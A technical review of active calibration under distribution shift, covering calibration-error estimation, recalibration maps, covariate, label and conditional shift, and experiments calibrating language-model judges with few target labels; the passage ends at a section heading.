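# Active calibration of learned models under distribution shift

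## Calibration, distribution shift and the labelling problem

Active calibration means choosing which new cases to label so that a small number of labels is enough to correct or measure the probabilities that a learned model attaches to its predictions. A model is calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out correct. Calibration is always relative to a population. A diagnostic classifier that is well calibrated on one hospital's patients can be badly calibrated at another hospital, or at the same one a year later, because the patients differ, the disease has become more common or doctors have changed the diagnostic criteria. Measuring the miscalibration requires true diagnoses for some of the new patients, and each diagnosis takes a specialist's time.

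Developers train and calibrate a model on one distribution, the source, and people then use it on a new one, the target. Much of the standard work on calibration assumes the two are the same.

### Ranking well with wrong probabilities

Let $S=f(X)$ be the probability that a model $f$ gives to its own prediction on input $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is not. Write $\eta(s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]$ for the true frequency of correct predictions among cases with score $s$. The calibration error over the whole population is

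$$\mathrm{CE}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\eta(S)-S\big| .$$

Some papers, including *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), instead use the root of the mean squared gap. That paper also gives the standard example of a calibrated model that is useless. If half the images in a set show dogs and half show cats, a model that always outputs 0.5 has zero calibration error but doesn't distinguish dogs from cats.

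Calibration can also fail while the ranking of the scores stays the same, and that failure matters more here. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn correct case scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one (ties count half). Any strictly increasing change to the scores keeps the order of every pair, so the AUROC stays the same even if the probabilities go from good to terrible. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, show this on language models that grade other models' answers. They took a correction fitted on one task, such as arithmetic problems, and applied it to another, such as reading comprehension. Averaged over 448 such transfers, the measured calibration error fell from 0.393 to 0.281 while the AUROC stayed at 0.611, so a team that monitored only the ranking would have missed the change.

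Higher accuracy does not guarantee better calibration either. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a small older image classifier, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. They explain that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

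### Estimating the error from a finite sample

Nobody observes $\eta(s)$ directly. The usual estimate, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ labelled cases into $M$ score bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Take a model whose scores on the target fall into three bands, and suppose for the moment that the true accuracies are known:

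| Band | Share of target cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.044. Overall confidence (0.909) also exceeds overall accuracy (0.865) by 0.044, but the two figures match only because the model is overconfident in every band. If accuracy in the low band were 0.70 instead of 0.50, the ECE would not change, but the overall difference would shrink to 0.024. Comparing the two averages therefore gives only a lower bound on calibration error.

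Wide bins hide calibration error because overconfidence in one part of a bin cancels underconfidence in another. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also construct cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error (in their root-mean-square version) is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, a recalibrated network had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

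Narrow bins have a different problem because each contains few labels, and the absolute value in the formula turns random scatter into apparent error. Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated and that one bin holds 20 cases with score 0.8. The observed accuracy will miss 0.8 by about 0.07 on average, and ECE counts misses in either direction as miscalibration. For the squared version of the error, Kumar and colleagues put the resulting bias at order $B/n$ for $B$ bins and $n$ labels. A correction from meteorology removes most of this bias by subtracting $\hat y_m(1-\hat y_m)/(n_m-1)$ from each bin's squared gap, where $\hat y_m$ is the observed accuracy and $n_m$ the number of labels in the bin.

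The bias is hard to measure on real data because the true error is unknown. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten real image classifiers and drew artificial samples from the curves, so that they could compute the true error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and bins with equal numbers of cases did consistently better than the more common bins of equal width. In a further simulation, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 labels, and with fewer than 500 labels only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. These labels were drawn at random from an unchanged distribution, which is close to the easiest case, so a few hundred target labels will often be too few to tell a mediocre model from a good one by ECE alone.

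### Proper scores

Partly for this reason, many studies report losses that need no bins. The Brier score and the log loss are

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\big[(S-Y)^2\big],\qquad \mathrm{LogLoss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y\log S+(1-Y)\log(1-S)\big].$$

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scores, meaning their expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probability. If the true frequency is 0.8, predicting 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.160 and an expected log loss of 0.50. Predicting 0.99 raises these to 0.196 and 0.93. Log loss rises more because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

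A proper score mixes calibration with the model's ability to tell cases apart. For the Brier score the split is exact:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\mathbb{E}\big[(S-\eta(S))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(S)(1-\eta(S))\big].$$

In the three-band example, if every case in a band has the band's mean confidence, the Brier score is 0.099, of which miscalibration accounts for only 0.003. Perfect recalibration would reduce the ECE from 0.044 to zero but barely change the Brier score. A small change in a proper score can therefore accompany a large change in calibration.

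### Recalibration maps

A recalibration map is a function, fitted on labelled data, that turns a fixed model's scores into better probabilities. Four kinds are in common use. For a score $s$, let $z=\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ be its log-odds and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which converts $z$ back to $s$.

| Map | New probability | Quantities to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(z/T)$, with $T>0$ | 1 |
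| Platt scaling | $\sigma(az+b)$ | 2 |
| Histogram binning | $\theta_m$ for every score in bin $m$ | $M$, one per bin |
| Isotonic regression | a step function with $\theta_1\le\theta_2\le\dots$ | the height and edges of every step; the data determine how many steps |

Temperature and Platt scaling usually fit their parameters by minimising log loss. The other two minimise squared error, so each bin in histogram binning outputs the average label of its cases. With more than two classes, temperature scaling divides all the model's raw class scores by the same $T$ before converting them into probabilities, so the top class and the accuracy stay the same.

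Each parameter of a calibration map must be estimated from labels, but a map with few parameters may not be flexible enough to correct the error. In the three-band example, a temperature of 1.18 corrects the high band exactly, but the middle band needs 1.58, and no finite temperature can move the low band from 0.60 to 0.50. Using 1.18 for all three bands halves the ECE, to 0.021. A Platt map that fits the high and middle bands exactly moves the low band to 0.42 instead of 0.50, which gives an ECE of 0.008. Histogram binning with three bins can remove the error completely if every bin has enough labels to estimate its calibrated probability.

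Using an inflexible calibration method has done little harm when the data distribution has not changed. Guo and colleagues reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single temperature, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. They also tried matrix scaling, a generalisation of Platt scaling that has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the error to 25.5%. All of these figures depend on their explicit assumption that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

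### Three kinds of distribution shift

According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier large comparison found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate under shift. Recent language models still have this problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give its confidence before and after it reasons through a problem. Training on mathematics improved calibration on two other question sets, one of them general trivia, but visible gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. The repair needed depends on which part of the distribution has moved. The source and target distributions are $p_s$ and $p_t$, and in this passage $y$ is the class itself.

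Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs, $p_t(x)\neq p_s(x)$, while $p_t(y\mid x)=p_s(y\mid x)$. This happens when a clinic begins to see older patients, provided that age is among the model's inputs and patients with the same record carry the same risk as before. Calibration can fail even though no individual probability has changed, because inputs with different probabilities can receive the same score. Suppose that two groups of patients both receive 0.8, and that the model is right for 90% of one group and 70% of the other. With equal numbers in each group, the score is calibrated. If the second group grows to nine tenths of the cases, the model is right for only 72% of the patients who receive 0.8.

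Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class keep the same distribution, $p_t(x\mid y)=p_s(x\mid y)$. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak in which many more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before. The assumption is reasonable when the class causes the input, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out for diseases and symptoms. Bayes' rule then gives the correction to the model's probabilities. If prevalence rises from 5% to 20%, every patient's odds of disease rise by a factor of $(0.20/0.05)/(0.80/0.95)=4.75$, so a patient whose score of 0.5 was calibrated at the old prevalence now has a 0.83 probability of disease.

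Conditional shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$ beyond what new class frequencies would produce. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that it can happen where classes depend on a frame of reference. For example, when an email provider tightens its definition of spam, the same message gets a different label. Afrin and Shihab tested an extreme version by leaving the distribution of scores unchanged and drawing the labels from $1-\eta(s)$ instead of $\eta(s)$. The unlabelled data look the same before and after such a change, so no method is guaranteed to repair calibration without either target labels or an assumption about the shift.

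### The labelling problem

Active calibration starts with a model, which is fixed at least initially, and a pool of unlabelled target cases on which the model can be run at almost no cost. A labelling budget limits how many true labels the team can buy, usually to a small fraction of the pool. An acquisition rule decides which case to label next, and it may use the inputs, the scores and all the labels bought so far. Random choice is the simplest rule and the baseline that other rules have to beat.

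The pool has to represent the population in which the model will work. Nishikawa-Toomey and Kirsch (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, identify ways in which standard selection methods fail when it does not. Selection also introduces its own shift, because the chosen cases no longer resemble the pool. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) points out that a standard estimator of calibration error assumes independent random draws, so it is no longer justified once a rule has picked the cases. In the three-band example, a labelled set with a third of its cases from each band would give an estimated error of 0.073, when the true error is 0.044. Importance weights correct this by making a sample from one distribution stand in for another. Here, they would make each band count in proportion to its share of the pool.

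The label may be less reliable than this description assumes. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on single hard labels with temperatures fitted on the full spread of human answers, using images and sentence pairs that were each labelled by dozens of people. The hard labels left the model overconfident in all nine configurations. They worsened the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.003 for images and by 0.045 to 0.134 for language, although the sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for its ambiguity, so some of the language gap may reflect that choice. A majority vote discards the disagreement between annotators, whereas a single answer from a randomly chosen annotator is noisy but preserves it on average.

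A team can use new labels in several ways. It can measure how wrong the current probabilities are, which leaves the model unchanged. The number of labels needed depends on the question. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) observes that detecting label shift takes fewer labels than detecting conditional shift, since only the class frequencies have to be compared. The team can also fit a recalibration map, which changes the probabilities but, if the map is strictly increasing, not the ranking. Retraining the model on the new labels can improve the ranking too, but it also changes the scores, so a map fitted earlier may no longer suit them. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* gives a rule for picking retraining cases that takes estimated calibration error into account.

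The remaining use is to certify a threshold, which means giving it a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. A common case is the prediction set, a list of candidate classes that must contain the true one at least, say, 90% of the time; the threshold decides which classes are included. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) concludes that, if the shift can take any form, a labelled sample from the target can certify the threshold for each class but unlabelled inputs cannot, although they can reveal that the inputs have changed.

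Certificates need many labels. Afrin and Shihab compared using 16 target labels to fit a temperature with using them for a certificate. Fitting a temperature lowered the average Brier score by 0.171 and made it worse in only 9% of transfers. The certificate was meant to prove that a map carried over from another task had too large a calibration error, but it never rejected a map in 2,688 checks. Individual results are noisy because each transfer had only 24 test items, but chance does not explain the lack of rejections. With 16 labels, the certificate's margin of error was wider than any plausible gap in accuracy.

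## When labels from the new distribution are needed

Without target labels, a correction is only as good as the assumption that ties the target to the source. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two targets that differ only in their labels. Every case in both targets has the same input and the same score. The model is right for 1/4 of the cases in target A and for 3/4 in target B. A label-free method receives identical data from the two, so it must return the same probability $q$ for both. Its calibration error is $|q-\tfrac14|$ on A and $|q-\tfrac34|$ on B, and

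$$\left|q-\tfrac14\right|+\left|q-\tfrac34\right|\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

At least one of the errors is therefore 1/4 or more. Answering $q=\tfrac12$ gives an error of exactly 1/4 on both targets, and no other answer has a smaller worst-case error. With five random target labels, however, the majority label identifies the right target about 90% of the time. If the true rates are 0 and 1 and no labels are available, the same argument gives a worst-case error of at least 1/2.

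The proof rules out a guarantee, and a similar argument rules one out for class-by-class prediction sets. A label-free method can still work well if one of the two targets can't occur. Every such method excludes some targets by assuming something about how labels depend on inputs.

### Weighting the source labels

Under covariate shift, the labelled source cases are still correct evidence about the target, but they come in the wrong proportions. For a recalibration map $g$ and a loss $\ell$ such as log loss,

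$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_t[\ell(g(S),Y)] &= \int \sum_y \ell(g(S(x)),y)\,p_t(y\mid x)\,p_t(x)\,dx\\
&= \int \sum_y \ell(g(S(x)),y)\,p_s(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x)\,dx\\
&= \mathbb{E}_s[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)} .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses the covariate-shift assumption to replace $p_t(y\mid x)$ with $p_s(y\mid x)$, and multiplies and divides by $p_s(x)$. That division requires the source to contain every kind of input that occurs in the target. The score must also be a fixed function of the input. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) uses the identity to fit recalibration maps by minimising the weighted loss on source labels. With exact weights and unlimited data, this gives the same map as minimising the loss on the target.

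In the previous section's example, both groups of patients receive a score of 0.8, but the model is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, and the second group grows from 50% to 90% of cases. The weights are $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for the first group and $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for the second. The weighted accuracy among source cases is $0.5\times0.2\times0.9+0.5\times1.8\times0.7=0.72$, which is the true accuracy in the target. Weights based on the scores alone would all equal 1 and would not correct the estimate, because every patient has the same score before and after the shift.

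Nobody knows the weights in practice. The usual way to estimate them is to train a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. If it gives input $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the target, and a share $\rho$ of its training cases came from there, then

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} .$$

Large weights are a problem even when they are exact, because a few source cases then decide the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is roughly $n/(1+\mathrm{Var}(w))$. In the example, 100 source labels have an effective sample size of about 61. If the second group had made up only 1% of the source, its weight would be 90, and 1,000 source labels would have an effective sample size of about 12. If the group had been absent from the source, no weighting could recover the accuracy on it. *Confidence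 Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of a map carried over from other data by a term that grows with the variance of the weights. Its methods reduce this term but need labelled data from several other domains, which they pool so that some of the data are likely to resemble the target. On Office-Home, a collection of images of 65 kinds of object in four visual styles, these methods had a calibration error 8.86 percentage points lower than earlier methods that also used unlabelled target images.

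Pampari and Ermon's own results depend heavily on whether they knew the weights. In one test they took two classes of small photographs and changed the ratio between them from 1:4 to 4:1. A temperature fitted on unweighted source labels left a calibration error of 0.124. Exact weights reduced it to 0.030, almost as low as the 0.027 they obtained with target labels. (Changing the class ratio is a label shift, but it is also a covariate shift if each image has only one possible label.)

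On Office-Home, weighting with estimated weights lowered the error of temperature scaling in six of the 12 transfers between the four styles and raised it in the other six. It lowered the error of Platt scaling in 11 transfers and left it unchanged in one. Pampari and Ermon's multi-class version of Platt scaling has many more parameters than a single temperature, so it probably fits the peculiarities of the source more closely and benefits more from weighting. Calibrating with target labels gave lower error than weighting in 11 of the 12 transfers with either map, but Pampari and Ermon used 30% of the target images for this comparison, which is more than 700 labels even for the smallest style.

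Covariate shift does not always require correction. If the model had been right for 80% of the patients in each group, the score of 0.8 would have stayed calibrated however the groups changed in size. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for confidence to be calibrated under covariate shift. The condition is weaker than requiring the source and target inputs to have the same distribution, and the paper turns it into a training loss that needs no target labels. They did this partly because importance weighting becomes unstable when the density ratios are large or unbounded.

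### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, the missing quantity is the frequency of each class in the target, $p_t(y)$. Once it is known, Bayes' rule corrects every probability. The standard way to estimate it from unlabelled cases is expectation-maximisation (EM), which Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe as two alternating steps. Let $\hat p_s(y\mid x_k)$ be the model's probability of class $y$ for target case $k$, and let $\pi(y)$ be the current estimate of the class frequency, which starts at the source value. The steps are

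$$q_k(y)=\frac{\frac{\pi(y)}{p_s(y)}\,\hat p_s(y\mid x_k)}{\sum_j \frac{\pi(j)}{p_s(j)}\,\hat p_s(j\mid x_k)},\qquad \pi(y)\leftarrow\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N q_k(y).$$

The first corrects each case for the current class frequencies, and the second averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies.

Suppose a model sorts patients into high-risk and low-risk groups. In the source, half of the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy fall into the high-risk group, so the calibrated scores for illness are 0.9 and 0.1. In the target, only 20% are ill, so 26% of patients fall into the high-risk group. Starting from a prevalence of 0.5, EM produces estimates of 0.31, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21, and converges to the true 0.20. The corrected probability of illness for the high-risk group is then 0.69, which matches the true rate of $0.18/0.26$.

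The correction depends on the model being calibrated on the source data. If the same model were overconfident and gave scores of 0.99 and 0.01, EM would estimate a prevalence of 0.26 and give the high-risk group a probability of 0.97, when the true rate is 0.69. Zhang and colleagues note that EM needs the whole vector of class probabilities to be calibrated, not just the top class. They propose a method that fixes the most confident predictions first and then updates the class frequencies one case at a time. It needs only the top class to be right after each update, and they report that it beat EM on two standard image datasets.

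An older alternative estimates the prevalence without using the scores. It measures on labelled source data how often the model puts each class in each group, then solves for the prevalence that would produce the observed group sizes. In the example, solving $0.26=0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)$ gives 0.20 whether or not the scores are overconfident. The scores still need recalibrating on the source before Bayes' rule can combine them with this prevalence. Results differ on which approach works better. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which EM with careful source calibration did best, but Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, got better results from a regularised version of the older method.

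Their purpose was to measure calibration error on the target. For each score bin, they estimate the true target frequency of a class as

$$\hat\eta_t(\text{bin})=\frac{\hat\omega\times\text{share of source cases in the bin and in the class}}{\text{share of target cases in the bin}},\qquad \hat\omega=\frac{\hat p_t(y)}{p_s(y)} .$$

This gives $0.4\times0.45/0.26=0.69$ for the high-risk group and 0.03 for the low-risk group, so using the old scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in the target would give a calibration error of about 0.11. Popordanoska and colleagues obtained reliable estimates on image collections whose class frequencies they had artificially changed, and the estimates improved when they used the true class weights instead of estimated ones. The method also requires that every class in the target appear in the source.

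Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In the example, under label shift, between 10% and 90% of the patients must fall into the high-risk group whatever the prevalence is, so a share of 95% would prove that something else had changed. A share of 26% fits label shift but doesn't confirm it.

### Using the model's own predictions as labels

Another approach, pseudo-labelling, treats the model's predictions on the target as true labels. Done directly, this makes calibration worse, because every prediction counts as correct and the best temperature is the one that pushes all confidence towards 1. *PseudoCal* (Hu, Liang et al., 2023) tested this on nine image tasks, and in each the calibration error almost exactly equalled the share of images the model got wrong. On one task, where the model's accuracy was 67.5%, the calibration error rose from 16.4% without correction to 32.5%.

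The alternative creates artificial cases on which the model can fail. It blends two target images that the model assigns to different classes, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, and labels the blend with the class the model assigned to the more heavily weighted image. The model then classifies the blend, and a prediction that differs from the label counts as an error. A temperature is fitted on many such blends, which include both errors and correct predictions. In the same task, this reduced the calibration error to 4.4%, compared with 2.3% for a temperature fitted on true target labels.

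The method relies on the cluster assumption that a model usually classifies cases far from the boundary between classes correctly and often misclassifies cases near it. A blend should then fail when its dominant image lies near a boundary. The direct evidence for this is thin. Blends and their dominant images were both right or both wrong in 61% to 66% of cases, while a model with 67.5% accuracy would reach 56% agreement by chance if it were equally accurate on blends. The method may work mainly because blends produce roughly the right overall mixture of confident errors and successes.

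Even so, the blending method did much better than importance weighting under real changes of visual style. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, the average calibration error of six adapted models was 12.6% without correction and 9.2% with a temperature fitted on the source. Two methods based on importance weights gave 8.8% and 17.7%, and the blending method gave 2.8%. It helped much less when the model was inaccurate. On sketches that one model classified with 22% accuracy, it reduced the error from 58.9% to 47.8%, whereas target labels would have reduced it to 5.9%. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can increase an error that is already small. Without target labels, a team can't tell which of these cases applies.

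### Label-free repairs on language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab tested several of these repairs against a small number of target labels, using 13 language-model judges: eight small open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four somewhat larger ones with 7 to 9 billion, and one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and wrote a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the candidate was. The questions came from eight domains, including arithmetic, reading comprehension, programming and summarisation, with 40 questions in each. Each judge was tested on all 56 ordered pairs of source and target domains, which gives 448 transfers for the eight small judges, 224 for the four larger ones and 56 for the commercial one. Repeating the 448 with answers from a second model brings the total to 1,176.

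Before testing real transfers, Afrin and Shihab built artificial targets from the judges' records so that they would know which kind of shift had occurred. The table gives the mean Brier score on the target. A judge that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Shift | Source Platt map | With estimated correction | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
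| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of domain | 0.362 | 0.362 | unknown |

The estimated correction is EM in the label-shift row and importance weighting in the others. Under strong covariate shift, weighting recovered all of the available improvement. However, that case was designed so that a Platt map would fit badly, and even the weighted map did no better than always predicting 0.5. Under label shift, EM achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Nothing helped under conditional shift, which is consistent with the impossibility argument.

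On real changes of domain, weighting made no difference. The classifier used to estimate the weights separated source from target questions almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Every source question therefore looked about equally unlike the target, and the weights were nearly equal after clipping and rescaling. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A value this high normally indicates that source and target are similar, so it is misleading without the classifier's AUROC.

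Afrin and Shihab conclude only that source and target barely overlap in the representation they used, which was built from the words and word pairs in each question. Some of the separation may also be due to overfitting, since the classifier learned from only 24 source and 16 target questions and they did not use cross-fitting, which would have kept its training and scoring questions apart. Either way, the failure does not show that the probability of a correct answer given the input had changed. EM raised the average Brier score on the real transfers by 0.023 and did harm in 49% of them, which suggests that a change in the frequency of correct answers was not the main problem.

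### How much 16 target labels add

For each target domain, a random split set aside 16 labelled questions for fitting a map and 24 for testing it. The source maps used 24 labels per source domain. The figures below are for the 448 transfers with small judges. Harm means a worse Brier score on the test questions than the judge's raw scores had.

| Correction | Labels used | Mean Brier score | Harm rate (95% interval) |
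|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | – |
| Source Platt | 24 source | 0.362 | 0.34 (0.18–0.48) |
| Source temperature | 24 source | 0.267 | 0.13 (0.02–0.26) |
| Temperature from the seven other domains | 168 source | 0.251 | 0.17 (0.03–0.37) |
| Target Platt | 16 target | 0.278 | 0.12 (0.00–0.31) |
| Target temperature | 16 target | 0.243 | 0.09 (0.00–0.24) |

The abstract compares target temperature scaling, with a harm rate of 0.09, with source Platt scaling, at 0.34, but these methods differ in both the calibration map and the origin of the labels. Replacing Platt scaling with temperature scaling while keeping the source labels lowers the harm rate to 0.13, and the interval around that rate overlaps heavily with the one for target temperature scaling. Target temperature scaling was best or tied for best on all ten random splits tested, so it probably has a small but real advantage over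 source temperature scaling.

Source Platt scaling did badly partly because 24 labels were too few to fit it. In 20% of the fits, the slope was nearly zero, which gives every answer about the same probability, roughly the accuracy in the source domain. Temperature scaling can't do this, because at most it pulls an overconfident judge's scores towards 0.5, which was nearly the best option for these judges. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 requires no labels and yields a Brier score of 0.250, which is better than source temperature scaling and only 0.007 worse than target temperature scaling.

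The number of transfers also makes the evidence look larger than it is. A map fitted on the target does not depend on the source, so the 448 transfers contain only 64 separate results for target temperature scaling, one for each judge and domain. The harm rate of 0.09 corresponds to six of those 64 results, each measured on 24 questions. Label quality is also a concern in two of the domains. For summarisation, a small language model decided most of the labels, and no human checked them.

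The stronger judges provide better evidence for using target labels, because both the source and target maps use Platt scaling. For the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the source map worsened the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317 and did harm in 55% of transfers, while the target map improved it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the source map worsened the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while the target map improved it to 0.180 and did no harm in any domain. Each target map used 16 labels, and the resulting scores are well below the 0.25 that a constant answer would get. However, only one of these judges was a frontier model, and Afrin and Shihab treat its results as descriptive.

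Better probabilities did not lead to better decisions in a separate test, where an answer was accepted if its probability was at least 0.5 and abstaining had a fixed cost. A Platt map fitted on the other domains moved many scores below the threshold, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the expected cost from 0.507 to 0.728.

### Accuracy gaps and the failure certificate

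A team with a few target labels can miss a failure of the old calibration map if it only checks for a large gap between source and target accuracy. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 1/4 and the other half 3/4, and these scores match how often the answers are correct on the source. If the two frequencies swap on the target, accuracy stays at 1/2 while the calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2.

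In the 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after source Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. It fell to 0.09 with the second set of answers. When Afrin and Shihab used the same 16 labels to measure the raw judge's Brier score directly, that score predicted the corrected judge's error better than the accuracy gap did, for both sets of answers.

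They also turned the accuracy gap into a certificate of failure. Let $\pi$ be the accuracy in a domain and $\mu(g)$ the average probability after applying map $g$. As in the three-band example, the difference between the two, $|\pi_t-\mu_t(g)|$ on the target, is a lower bound on calibration error. Going through the source gives a weaker bound,

$$\mathrm{CE}_t(g)\;\ge\;\Delta_\pi-\Delta_\mu-r_s ,$$

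where $\Delta_\pi$ is the accuracy gap between source and target, $\Delta_\mu$ is the gap between their average probabilities, and $r_s$ is the difference between accuracy and average probability on the source, all taken as absolute values.

To allow for sampling error, the certificate replaces these quantities with their estimates and subtracts $4\epsilon_s+2\epsilon_t$, where

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(4(K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

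for $K$ candidate maps, $n$ labels in the domain and a failure probability of $\delta$. It rejects a map if the result exceeds a chosen tolerance. A map that passes has not been shown to be good.

With six maps, $\delta=0.05$ and 16 labels in each domain, $\epsilon$ is 0.44 and the total subtraction is 2.67. Two accuracies can differ by at most 1, so no data could have produced a rejection in the 2,688 real checks. At a tolerance of 0.10, rejection becomes possible only above about 140 labels per domain. In simulations with known truth, the certificate used 512 labels to detect 2% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10, and 1,024 labels to detect 13%. Nearly all maps exceeded that tolerance, but many may still have improved on the raw scores, so this definition of harm differs from the one used for the harm rates.

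The low detection rate is partly due to the certificate's use of the source distribution. The bound $|\pi_t-\mu_t(g)|$ needs only target labels and is never smaller than the expression the certificate uses. Estimating it directly would require subtracting only $2\epsilon_t$. With 1,024 labels, this subtraction is 0.11 instead of 0.33, so a certificate based on the target alone could detect much smaller failures with the same labels.

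## How calibration error falls as randomly chosen labels are added

Labeling randomly chosen examples from the target is the baseline for every acquisition rule. These examples are independent draws from the population in which the model will be used, so ordinary estimation theory applies to them under any kind of shift. This theory gives the rate at which calibration error falls as labels are added and shows which part of the error more labels cannot remove.

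Let $\hat g$ be a recalibration map fitted on $n$ random labels. Its average squared error is

$$R(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g(S)-\eta(S))^2\big],$$

where $\eta(S)$ is the true frequency at the model's original score. This is also the amount by which the Brier score of the new probabilities exceeds the best score that any map could reach. Its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) error, is never smaller than the calibration error of the new probabilities.

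The error has two parts, estimation noise and misfit. Estimation noise arises because a different random sample would have given a slightly different map, and it shrinks as labels are added. Misfit is the error that remains even when the map has its best possible parameters. No single temperature corrects all three bands of the earlier example, so temperature scaling leaves some error there however many labels the team buys.

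### The best number of bins

In histogram binning, the number of bins controls both parts. Suppose that $B$ bins hold equal numbers of cases. Each bin then has about $n/B$ labels, and if a single label has variance $v$, the average label in a bin has variance $vB/n$. Misfit arises because every case in a bin receives the same probability although the true frequency varies across the bin. If the true frequency rises evenly by a total of $K$ from the lowest-scored case to the highest, it rises by $K/B$ within each bin, and its average squared distance from the bin's mean is $K^2/(12B^2)$. Together,

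$$R(B)\approx\frac{vB}{n}+\frac{K^2}{12B^2}.$$

More bins increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$B^*=\left(\frac{K^2n}{6v}\right)^{1/3},\qquad R(B^*)=\frac{K^2}{4B^{*2}} .$$

The best number of bins therefore grows as $n^{1/3}$, and the squared error falls as $n^{-2/3}$. The RMS error falls as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes $2^3=8$ times as many labels.

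Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove a high-probability bound of the same form, $B/n+1/B^2$ up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the true frequency never falls as the score rises and that it has no sudden jumps. In their simulations, the noise grew as $B^{0.93}$ and fell as $n^{-0.97}$, while the misfit fell as $B^{-1.75}$, close to the predicted exponents. If jumps are possible, their bound on the misfit weakens to order $1/B$. Balancing that against the noise gives about $\sqrt n$ bins, and halving the RMS error then takes 16 times as many labels.

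Wide bins make the probabilities worse at separating likely successes from likely failures, but do not make them miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues call this loss of separation the sharpness risk. A comparison that reports only calibration error will therefore favour too few bins, whereas the Brier score includes both calibration error and sharpness risk.

### Maps with a fixed number of parameters

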